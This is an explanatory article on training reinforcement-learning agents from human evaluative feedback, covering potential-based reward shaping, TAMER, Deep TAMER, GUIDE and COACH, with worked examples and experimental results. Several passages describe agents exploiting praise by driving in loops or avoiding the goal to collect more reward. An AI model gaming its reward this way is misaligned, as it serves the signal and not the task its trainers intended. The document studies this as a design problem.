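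These dogs had no reward except what people gave them, so the experiments were a harsher test of reward shaping than usual. A penalty on each step can outweigh the reward from a loop. The average loop in the first experiment earned 1.20 over six moves, or 0.2 per move, so without discounting, any step penalty above 0.2 would have been enough. Pacing along the path is harder to prevent because it earns praise on every move, so the step penalty has to exceed the praise itself. A designer can make the praise smaller than the penalty by lowering $\beta$, but the advice then has less effect on learning too.

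### Shaping rewards that leave the goal alone

A better remedy would be to restrict the form of the extra reward so that no loop can ever pay. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the starting point is that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop should add up to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of such rewards. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

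$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential works like height on a hillside. Without discounting, the agent gains reward by climbing and loses the same amount by coming back down, so a round trip earns nothing. In the bicycle example, the agent would get +3 for each stretch towards the goal and −3 for each stretch away from it.

According to the theorem, adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are best. The reason is visible when one adds up the extra rewards along any course of action from a state $s_0$:

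$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total depends only on where the agent starts. Every action value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

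If the task ends at the goal, the goal's potential must be zero for the extra rewards to add up to the same total on every drive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −20 in every state before the goal produces an extra reward of $0.9 \times (-20) + 20 = 2$ per step, which is what the trainer gave. Her +2 was wrong only for the last step, into the goal, where the formula gives $0 + 20 = 20$. She would have had to give ten times her usual praise when the car arrived, to make up for the praise it loses by finishing. Every drive would then earn the same discounted total of 20 from her, and the −1 per step would again decide which drive was best.

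Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. A designer who knows the task well may be able to violate the condition without changing the best policy, but has no general guarantee.

The guarantee covers the policy the agent eventually learns but not how fast it learns, which depends on $\Phi$. The ideal potential is the best achievable value of each state, since this leaves the agent almost nothing to learn, but a designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent. Rough estimates can still help. For an agent crossing a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

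Raw human evaluations don't have the required form. A trainer would have to take back exactly as much for a retreat as she gave for the advance, but the people in Ho and colleagues' experiments took back much less. She would also have to respond to the same move in the same way every time, whereas real trainers praise a correct step less as the learner improves. And a potential applies to states, so two actions that lead from one state to the same next state must earn the same extra reward. A trainer would therefore have to give a robot the same evaluation for placing a cup gently on a shelf as for slamming it down in the same spot, even though she would want to praise the first and criticize the second.

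### Attempts to make human advice fit the theorem

Eric Wiewiora and co-workers dealt with the last of these problems in 2003 by giving a potential to each state-action pair. In their "look-ahead advice", which Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, relate to their own methods, the extra reward is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The values that the agent learns from this reward are too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, and the error is largest for the very actions that the adviser favours. The agent therefore has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back whenever it chooses an action.

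For an agent with a table of values, the arithmetic has a surprising consequence. Let $Z = Q + \Phi$ be the number by which the agent chooses. If one puts $F$ into the update and collects the terms, the result is the ordinary update for $Z$, with no human term in it:

$$Z(s,a) \leftarrow Z(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Z(s',a') - Z(s,a)\right]$$

The advice changes only the starting value of $Z$, which is $\Phi$ instead of zero. The agent behaves exactly like an unadvised one that began with a better first guess, and experience gradually overwrites that guess, so the advice can't do lasting harm. This also means that a "yes" used as a potential is no longer a reward, because the agent does not collect it again each time it repeats the action.

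Anna Harutyunyan and co-workers wanted to keep the trainer's evaluations as rewards and still have the guarantee. Their method, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), works backwards from the evaluations to a potential. The agent keeps a second table, $\Phi$, and trains it on the trainer's evaluations with the sign reversed. When the second table has settled,

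$$\Phi(s,a) = -H(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = H(s,a)$$

The extra reward now has the potential-based form and equals the trainer's evaluation, and the agent adds it to the environment's reward. Since the second table starts at zero, the method leaves out Wiewiora's step of adding $\Phi$ back when choosing an action.

Paniz Behboudian and co-workers showed in 2020 that this breaks the guarantee. A simple example shows the problem without the full proof. If the agent receives exactly $H$ on top of the environment reward, this is the same as plain reward shaping, and the agent can again learn to drive in loops. With +2 of praise for every step, it would again learn a value of 6.5 for a ten-step drive and 10 for an endless one. The second table would hold −13 and −20 for these drives. Adding those numbers back gives the task's true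 values, −6.5 and −10, which rank the short drive first.

Adding the missing step corrects the method but removes its benefit. The second table starts at zero, so the agent gets no head start, and Behboudian and co-workers found that the corrected version failed to speed up learning even when the advice was good. In their alternative, the agent learns $Q$ from the environment's reward alone and keeps the advice in the second table. It chooses actions using $Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$, where the minus sign undoes the earlier reversal. The weight $\xi$ shrinks to zero during learning, so the advice influences the agent's choices early on but not at the end.

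### Using the evaluation to choose actions

Knox and Stone had reached a similar answer by experiment ten years earlier, in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They compared eight ways for an agent to use human reward together with environment reward, which they call "MDP reward". A person first trained an agent with TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's evaluation of any state-action pair. A second agent then learned from the environment reward with the help of these predictions, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, which stayed fixed. The second agent used SARSA, a method closely related to Q-learning that updates from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

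| | What the agent does with $\hat{H}$ | Later name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds $\beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ to the environment reward | Reward shaping |
| 2 | Takes $\hat{H}(s,a)$ as one more input when it estimates $Q$ | |
| 3 | Starts with a multiple of $\hat{H}$ as its estimate of $Q$ | |
| 4 | Adds $\beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)$ both when it chooses and when it updates | Q augmentation |
| 5 | Gets an extra action, "do what $\hat{H}$ rates highest" | |
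| 6 | Adds $\beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)$ only when it chooses | Action biasing |
| 7 | With some probability takes the action that $\hat{H}$ rates highest, and otherwise chooses for itself | Control sharing |
| 8 | Gets extra reward when the best $\hat{H}$ in its new state is higher than in the last one | |

To see how action biasing works, suppose the car's table has entries of −4.2 for left and −4.0 for right in some state, and the trainer's predicted evaluations are +1 and −1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent compares −3.7 with −4.5 and goes left. It then updates the entry for left using only the environment's reward of −1, so the trainer's evaluation is never added to the table. If the entry for right later exceeds the entry for left by more than 1, the agent goes right despite the advice. With control sharing, the size of the difference doesn't matter. If the probability of following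 the trainer is 0.9, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted evaluation at least 90% of the time, however low that action's entry in the table.

Four of the eight methods (1, 4, 6 and 7) did well enough in Mountain Car for Knox and Stone to test them further in 2012. Method 8, which is close to the potential-based form but omits the discount factor, was not among them. Its potential records how good the trainer's favourite action is in each state but not which action that is, so it loses most of the trainer's feedback.

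To succeed in the 2012 tests, a method had to beat both an agent without human help and an agent that simply followed $\hat{H}$, in both total reward over the whole run and performance at the end. One task was Mountain Car, with predictions from two trainers and at least 40 runs of 500 episodes. The other was cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives +1 for every step until the pole tips too far.

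Action biasing and control sharing met the full standard in both tasks, and neither was clearly better than the other. Q augmentation met it in cart pole but scored significantly lower than those two. In Mountain Car, Q augmentation and reward shaping both beat the unaided agent but didn't meet the full standard. In cart pole, reward shaping made no significant difference even at the best weight that Knox and Stone tried. Action biasing and control sharing, which affect only the choice of action, were also the least sensitive to the weight. This matters because a designer seldom has time to test many weights.

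Positive loops can hardly explain the result in cart pole, where the aim is to keep going for as long as possible. An agent that prolongs the episode to earn more praise is doing the task. Knox and Stone attribute the result to the indirect way reward shaping steers the agent. The extra reward changes what the agent does next only by distorting its values, which the agent then needs more experience to correct. Action biasing changes the choice immediately and leaves the values alone. Q augmentation does both, and its results fell in between.

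Knox and Stone point out that, for an agent with a finite table, Q augmentation is equivalent to Wiewiora's look-ahead advice with $\beta\hat{H}$ as the potential. In these tests, this method, which has a theoretical guarantee, did better than raw reward shaping but worse than steering the agent's choices.

The ranking is consistent, but it comes from only two small tasks, one learning algorithm and three sets of predictions. One of the researchers supplied the set for cart pole. All the methods received the same fixed predictions, so the tests didn't measure how a live trainer reacts when an agent starts to exploit her praise. Later work compared reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing when the advice contains errors.

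### Fading out the human term

In all these methods except Q augmentation, Knox and Stone reduced the weight of the human term after every episode. In the 2010 experiments they multiplied it by 0.98, which halves it in 34 episodes and leaves about 13% after 100. They did this because the two signals have opposite strengths. Human reward is rich in information, because a trainer can judge a move without waiting for the end of the drive, but trainers make mistakes. Environment reward contains little information per step but is correct by definition, since it defines the task. In Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, agents that learned only from people improved quickly, then often levelled off at a lower performance than agents that learned from the environment. Reducing the weight of the human term is meant to keep the fast early improvement without limiting the agent's final performance.

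It also limits the damage from loops, though agents recover differently under reward shaping and action biasing. With reward shaping, the agent's table still contains the old praise when the weight reaches zero. At a learning rate of 0.25, each new visit to a state-action pair removes a quarter of the excess, so about a tenth remains after eight visits. The excess takes longer to shrink if the entries for later states are also inflated. An agent that prefers its old loop may also be slow to visit the states where it would discover the mistake. With action biasing, the table contains no praise to unlearn.

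A fixed schedule suits a trainer who gives her feedback at the start. If she first steps in after 300 episodes, a weight that began at 1 has shrunk to about 0.002, and her feedback will barely affect the agent. To let her train the agent at any time, Knox and Stone vary the weight across state-action pairs. The weight rises for pairs similar to those she has recently evaluated and falls slowly after she stops, until the agent is learning from the environment alone.

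All of this assumes that the environment reward is right and complete, as it is in Mountain Car. But suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for picking up litter, and its owner says "no" whenever it scratches the floor. If the designer fades out the owner's evaluations, the robot will eventually go back to scratching the floor wherever that is the quickest way to the litter.

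## Learning to predict the human's evaluation

A designer who doesn't want the agent to go beyond what its trainer teaches can leave out the environment reward and have the agent learn only from the trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone (2009) designed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for this purpose in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER agent takes the action it predicts the trainer would rate highest.

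### The algorithm

TAMER assumes that the trainer evaluates by some rule $H(s,a)$, which she could not write down herself. The agent fits a model of it, $\hat{H}(s,a)$. When the task is slow enough for her to react to each action, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It observes the state $s$ and takes the action with the highest prediction, $a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')$.
2. The trainer presses a key for good ($h = +1$) or bad ($h = -1$), or does nothing.
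3. If she pressed a key, $h$ becomes the label for the pair $(s,a)$, and the agent adjusts the model to reduce the squared error $\left(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\right)^2$.

This is ordinary supervised learning, like fitting a curve to labelled points. Suppose the car is rolling left at position −0.8, the predictions for its three actions are all zero, and it happens to accelerate right. With a learning rate of 0.2, a "no" lowers the prediction for right to −0.2, so the car tries another action the next time it is in this state. If it accelerates left and she says "yes", the prediction for left rises to +0.2 and the car keeps choosing it. The predictions don't have to reach −1 or +1, because only their order affects the choice.

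The trainer's disapproval also makes the agent explore. Knox and Stone found that their agents needed no random actions, because disapproval of one action eventually leads the agent to try another. But if the trainer doesn't know about a good action, she will approve of a mediocre one, and the agent will stay with it.

When she presses nothing, the original algorithm skips the update, because she may have looked away or may have stopped training altogether.

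The original version of TAMER learns from human reward alone, although it has a reputation for adding human reward to environment reward. Knox and Stone used the environment reward only to score the results. The word "shaping" probably causes some of the confusion. Knox and Stone used it as animal trainers do, to mean rewarding increasingly close approximations to the desired behaviour, and they noted that TAMER does not combine the two signals. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* nevertheless states that TAMER can be interpreted as a form of reward shaping, while *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately classes it as reward replacement. Knox and Stone did combine TAMER with environment reward a year after the original version, in their comparison of eight methods.

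### Why TAMER ignores future reward

A Q-learning agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. TAMER relies on the trainer to judge each action's long-term effects. In the Mountain Car task, for example, she might praise the car for driving up the hill away from the goal because it will gain speed on the way down. TAMER treats her praise as an action value that already includes this later benefit. The agent therefore maximises only the next evaluation, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero. This also means it can't learn to repeat a loop of actions just to accumulate praise.

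An agent that plans ahead could in principle learn a route from one reward at the goal, but the trainer has to teach a TAMER agent which way to go at each point. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe this as having to micromanage the agent.

They built VI-TAMER to find out whether an agent could look further ahead. It keeps TAMER's model of the trainer but treats the predictions as rewards, and it uses value iteration, a standard planning method, to update the value of every state over and over:

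$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Unlike TAMER, VI-TAMER needs these probabilities in advance. When $\gamma = 0$, the second term is zero, so the agent chooses actions exactly as TAMER does.

People recruited online trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, reaching the water ended the episode, and robots did worse the more they valued future reward. In 35 of 42 cases, the trainer's evaluations contained at least one loop of moves that the robot could repeat for a net gain in reward. In the second experiment, the robot returned to the start after reaching the water and kept accumulating reward. Robots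 with a discount factor of 0.99 then did about as well as those with low discount factors.

Knox and Stone then ran further tests on the robots that had learned the route. When they started the robots with $\gamma = 0.99$ on squares off the route, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten squares tested. When they blocked the route two squares short of the water, 9 of those 19 still got there within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower values. So some of the robots with $\gamma = 0.99$ had learned where the water was as well as how to get there, even though their trainers used the same two keys as everyone else. The result for the squares off the route is less certain, because robots with different discount factors may have visited those squares at different rates during training.

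Some later papers use the name TAMER for an agent that plans in this way. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), for example, describes a TAMER agent that learns action values from predicted human reward, though it notes the difference from the original TAMER.

### Which action was the "no" about?

In the 2009 version of Mountain Car, the agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for trainers to judge single actions. Knox and Stone handled this credit assignment problem by spreading each evaluation over the recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was judging that step.

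They start from a probability density $f$ for the delay between an action and the trainer's response. If a step began $t_i$ seconds before the keypress and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and for Mountain Car they made $f$ flat from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

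Suppose the car is rolling up the left-hand slope. It accelerates left, then right by mistake, then left twice more, and the trainer presses "no" just as the fourth step ends. All predictions start at zero, each step has its own entry in the model, and the learning rate is 0.2.

| Action | Seconds before the keypress | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
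| Left | 0.45–0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| Right (the mistake) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| Left | 0.15–0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Left | 0–0.15 | none | 0 | 0 |

The mistake gets less than half of the blame, and two good moves get the rest. The agent can't tell them apart from a single keypress, but it can from many, because the mistake keeps falling inside the window while the moves around it vary, and the human also praises the good moves at other times.

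The way the agent fits the evaluation matters too. TAMER compares $h$ with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2$$

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, instead compare $h$ with each prediction separately, and use the credit as a weight on the error:

$$c_i\left(h - \hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

They expected this to be closer to what trainers mean, since a trainer usually has one state-action pair in mind. In the example, though, it pulls all three predictions towards −1. The original formula also allows a solution in which the prediction for the mistake is −2.67 and the prediction for each of the two good moves stays at zero, because 0.375 × (−2.67) is −1.

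Choosing $f$ is the harder problem, because reaction time is only part of the delay. When Warnell and colleagues had people train an agent to play a bowling game, the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. A flat window from about 0.2 to 4 seconds (tested with nine trainers) worked better than the skewed gamma distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested (tested with eight). The gamma distribution did worse because it puts only about 1% of the credit on delays of more than two seconds, whereas the flat window puts more than half there.

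A designer therefore has to consider how long the result of an action takes to appear. For the maze robot, which moved every 0.8 seconds, Knox and Stone used a window of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. The choice of window may sometimes hardly matter. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to learning from demonstrations, reports success rates of 69%, 71% and 76% in a navigation task with windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second. With five runs per window and standard deviations of about 45 percentage points, those differences could easily be due to chance.

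### Tetris, Mountain Car and bowling

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so each evaluation could apply to a single placement. They told the trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. The best competing method that also learned after every move had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that played hundreds of games before showing any improvement eventually cleared far more lines, and one genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

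In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared the others with two SARSA agents that learned from the environment reward, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. The TAMER agents beat the 3-episode SARSA agent throughout and the 20-episode one for five episodes, after which it caught up. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both SARSA agents, while those with the five worst fell somewhat behind the 20-episode one. Knowing how to program apparently didn't help, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

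Both of these agents used linear models with inputs that the researchers had designed by hand. Deep TAMER replaced the linear models with a neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images. Warnell and colleagues tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where each state consists of two images with 51,200 pixel values in total. Nobody can press a key often enough to train a large network from scratch, so they trained one part of the network before the trainer arrived. That part learned to compress images from random play into 100 numbers, and only the small remaining part had to learn from her evaluations. The agent also stored all her evaluations, about a thousand in a session, and reused them for an extra update every ten steps.

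Nine people played the game twice, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their trainers. The original linear TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two deep reinforcement learning methods in the same 15 minutes. Those two methods had also failed at this game after 50 to 100 million training steps. The comparison no longer reflects what reinforcement learning can do, but the experiment shows that people can use evaluation to train an agent that plays a game better than they do.

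### Real-time evaluation since Deep TAMER

Most of the early studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm. The recruits trained agents to bowl, to find treasure in a maze that the agent could only partly see, and to catch another player in a similar maze. They evaluated the agent at every step by where they hovered a mouse in a window, instead of by pressing keys.

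A continuous signal simplifies credit assignment. The system shifts the whole stream of evaluations earlier by a fixed delay, two seconds for bowling and one second for the mazes. The researchers chose these delays by trying the tasks themselves, so evaluations from a slower person would still be matched to the wrong steps. People with faster reflexes trained better agents in the chasing game.

GUIDE adds the person's evaluations to the environment reward and learns long-term values from the total, so it is a form of reward shaping rather than a version of TAMER. It does take the idea of modeling the trainer from TAMER. While the person gives feedback, for up to ten minutes, a second network learns to predict her evaluations. After she leaves, that network supplies the evaluations in her place.

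In the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learner's without human feedback, and GUIDE reached that learner's final level in half the time. There was little difference in bowling. GUIDE also beat an updated Deep TAMER in the mazes by up to 40 percentage points, but this comparison does not isolate the benefit of continuous feedback, because Deep TAMER had no access to the environment reward and, unlike GUIDE, did not account for future rewards.

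The same recordings later revealed a problem with predicting the evaluations directly. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found near-identical stretches of behaviour, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. They suspect that trainers raise their standards, rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the target, but lapses of attention would produce a similar pattern. In either case, a network trained to match every score has to fit contradictory labels.

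Their remedy, Pref-GUIDE, assumes that a person's standards hold steady for about five seconds. It compares every pair of the ten evaluations in such a window, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. The trainer still only evaluates, and software turns her scores into preferences afterwards.

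Agents that continued training with these models did better than GUIDE in all three tasks when the feedback came from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each comparison and trained on the share of votes. This gave the best results overall, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. But it used ten minutes of feedback from each of 50 people, over eight hours in total, so the result doesn't show what one person can teach in ten minutes.

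Other researchers are changing the signal. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) works towards reading evaluations from brain activity, so that the trainer would not have to press anything. In robotics, *OHP-RL* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which a person takes over when the robot is going wrong, and the robot learns from the intervention, which is informative advice.

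### What the model fills in

A table of evaluations covers only the state-action pairs the trainer has already judged. In Mountain Car she would have to judge 1,200 pairs, and in Bowling a table would be almost useless because the exact same image rarely appears twice. A model that predicts her evaluations extends each one to similar pairs. If she approves of accelerating left at position −0.8, the prediction for accelerating left at −0.78 rises too.

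Whether this is right depends on what the model treats as similar. A model that left out velocity, for example, would wrongly predict the same praise for a car rolling right at the same position.

The agent makes such errors worse by choosing the action with the highest predicted evaluation. Suppose it reaches a state that nobody has evaluated, where all eight actions are equally good and the predictions are off by random amounts. It will pick the action whose prediction is too high by the largest amount. This does little lasting harm while the trainer is watching, because she sees the result and says "no", but once she has left, nobody corrects the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE's model on one in five recorded runs, which they had kept out of its training. But those runs came from the same sessions as the training runs, so they can't show how well the model predicts evaluations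 of behaviour that the agent develops later.

Predicting zero where there is no feedback also introduces a bias. Most trainers give more praise than blame, so an unvisited state with a value of zero looks worse than a familiar one. Knox and Stone saw this when they tested a version of VI-TAMER that mainly updated states near the robot, as planners for large problems usually have to. The typical robot took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 when the planner updated every state equally. Many robots kept returning to squares where they had already earned praise. Trainers could evaluate only the moves a robot had made, so they could not tell it that the squares near the water were better.

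## Evaluations that depend on how the agent has been behaving

A model like TAMER's relies on the trainer giving about the same evaluation each time she sees the same action in the same situation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption and found that people praised a step from one learner and scolded the same step from another, depending on how the learner had behaved before.

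### The same step from three dogs

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The grid had two rows of five tiles, with the yellow tile in the bottom right corner, and the dog started one tile to the right of the bottom left corner (Wang, 2020, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, a thesis by one of the experimenters).

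A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles. A "good" dog took the shortest route around them. An "alright" dog also avoided them but wasted time by first stepping left, away from the goal.

The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of its behaviour. The participant then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. In the first two runs the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, whatever the participant had done. Everyone therefore rated the same opening step to the left, and only the dog's past differed:

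| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. People within a group disagreed a lot. Half of the people whose dog had previously behaved badly rated the step 24 or higher, but enough of the others disapproved to pull the mean down to 9.8. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

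Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain a change from praise to blame.

This is a problem for any method that treats R as a fixed property of the state-action pair, because evaluations from different stages of training are not comparable. Suppose a trainer gives a beginner +5 for a mediocre action because it is an improvement. Later she gives only +1 for the best action, because she now expects good behaviour. A model that treats both numbers as points on the same scale will rate the mediocre action higher. Reward shaping has the same problem, because it incorporates the early praise into the agent's action values.

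### The advantage as a model of the trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people evaluating an action report something close to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, contrasts this with reading an evaluation as the action's value under the best policy, which doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour.

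Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves well in every other state, so these values don't change while it learns what to do here. The advantages then depend only on its habits in this state:

| What the agent usually does here | Its average value | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
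| Almost always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each action a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 while the agent prefers the worst action and −5 once it prefers the best. A trainer who gives feedback like this can encourage a beginner's imperfect actions and raise her standards later. Her praise also fades by itself as the agent adopts a good action, and she reacts more strongly to big improvements than to small ones. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, professional animal trainers learn to do all three deliberately. Wang compares this kind of feedback to school grades, where a B may delight a student who usually gets Cs and disappoint one who usually gets an A+.

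The results of the dog experiment only partly fit this proposal. A dog that always steps left at the start is doing what it usually does, so the step has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. If trainers reported only the advantage, they would never scold a bad habit. The participants had been asked for the fastest route, and they apparently judged the dog against that goal as well as against its past behavior.

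Wang acknowledges that real feedback is richer than the advantage and sometimes unpredictable. The evidence that evaluations depend on the learner's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they follow this formula.

### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built the proposal into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An ordinary actor-critic method has two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how good each state is and uses these estimates to work out whether a step went better or worse than expected:

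$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If the critic's estimates are right, the average of $\delta$ over everything that could happen next is the advantage of the action. A trainer who reports the advantage is therefore already doing the critic's job. COACH leaves out the critic and the environment reward, and puts her feedback $f$ directly into the policy update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

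Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ gives more weight to rare actions, which the trainer has fewer chances to evaluate.

In Mountain Car, suppose the policy has a preference for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula, $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a}/\sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. All three preferences start at zero, so each action has a probability of 33%. With a learning rate of 0.3, if the car accelerates left and the trainer gives +1, the preference for left rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1 each, which raises the probability of accelerating left to about 40%. If she gives no feedback, the preferences don't change, so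 she can stop once she is satisfied.

The word "convergent" in the name depends on a condition. On average, the feedback has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q_\pi(s,a) - v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. The updates then follow the policy gradient, and the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it, although a very different policy might be better. The advantage meets this condition, and so does the action value itself.

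A trainer can also be somewhat generous and still meet the condition. If the trainer adds 3 points to every evaluation in a state, the extra points favor all the actions equally, so their effects cancel out on average.

The condition is also demanding because $Q_\pi$ depends on what this particular agent will do next, mistakes included. Backing up the left-hand hill is a good move for a car that will then accelerate down it, but much less useful for one that will coast at the top. The trainer can't see the agent's probabilities, so she has to estimate its policy from the actions she has watched. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback has improved a policy. The condition also applies to the size of the feedback, but a trainer with two buttons supplies only its sign.

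### Feedback for earlier actions

For faster tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues added two mechanisms to make what they call Real-time COACH. The first is a fixed delay of $d$ steps to allow for reaction time. The second is an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that lets one evaluation affect several of them:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

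At $\lambda = 0$, feedback affects only the action from $d$ steps ago. The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the further back it reaches.

The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the delay was set to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The trainer's controller had buttons for −1, +1 and +4. The −1 and +1 buttons used $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves an action's share of the credit about every 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used $\lambda = 0.9999$, so an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70% of its share. The trainer could therefore use +1 to praise a single movement and +4 to praise a whole performance.

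Long traces can cause problems when feedback is frequent. Wang reports that they can destabilise learning if the trainer gives only the sign of the advantage, and therefore recommends separate buttons.

### Tests with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in an eight-by-five grid. The goal gave a reward of +5, and six cells on the direct route to it gave −1 each. They ran every combination of algorithm and simulated trainer 99 times.

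| What the simulated trainer reported | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did badly without a trace, reasonably well with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
| Mainly +1 for each step that matched a best policy | Did badly, avoiding the goal to collect more praise | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| The advantage under the current policy | Did badly for most of training; 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Started very badly; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

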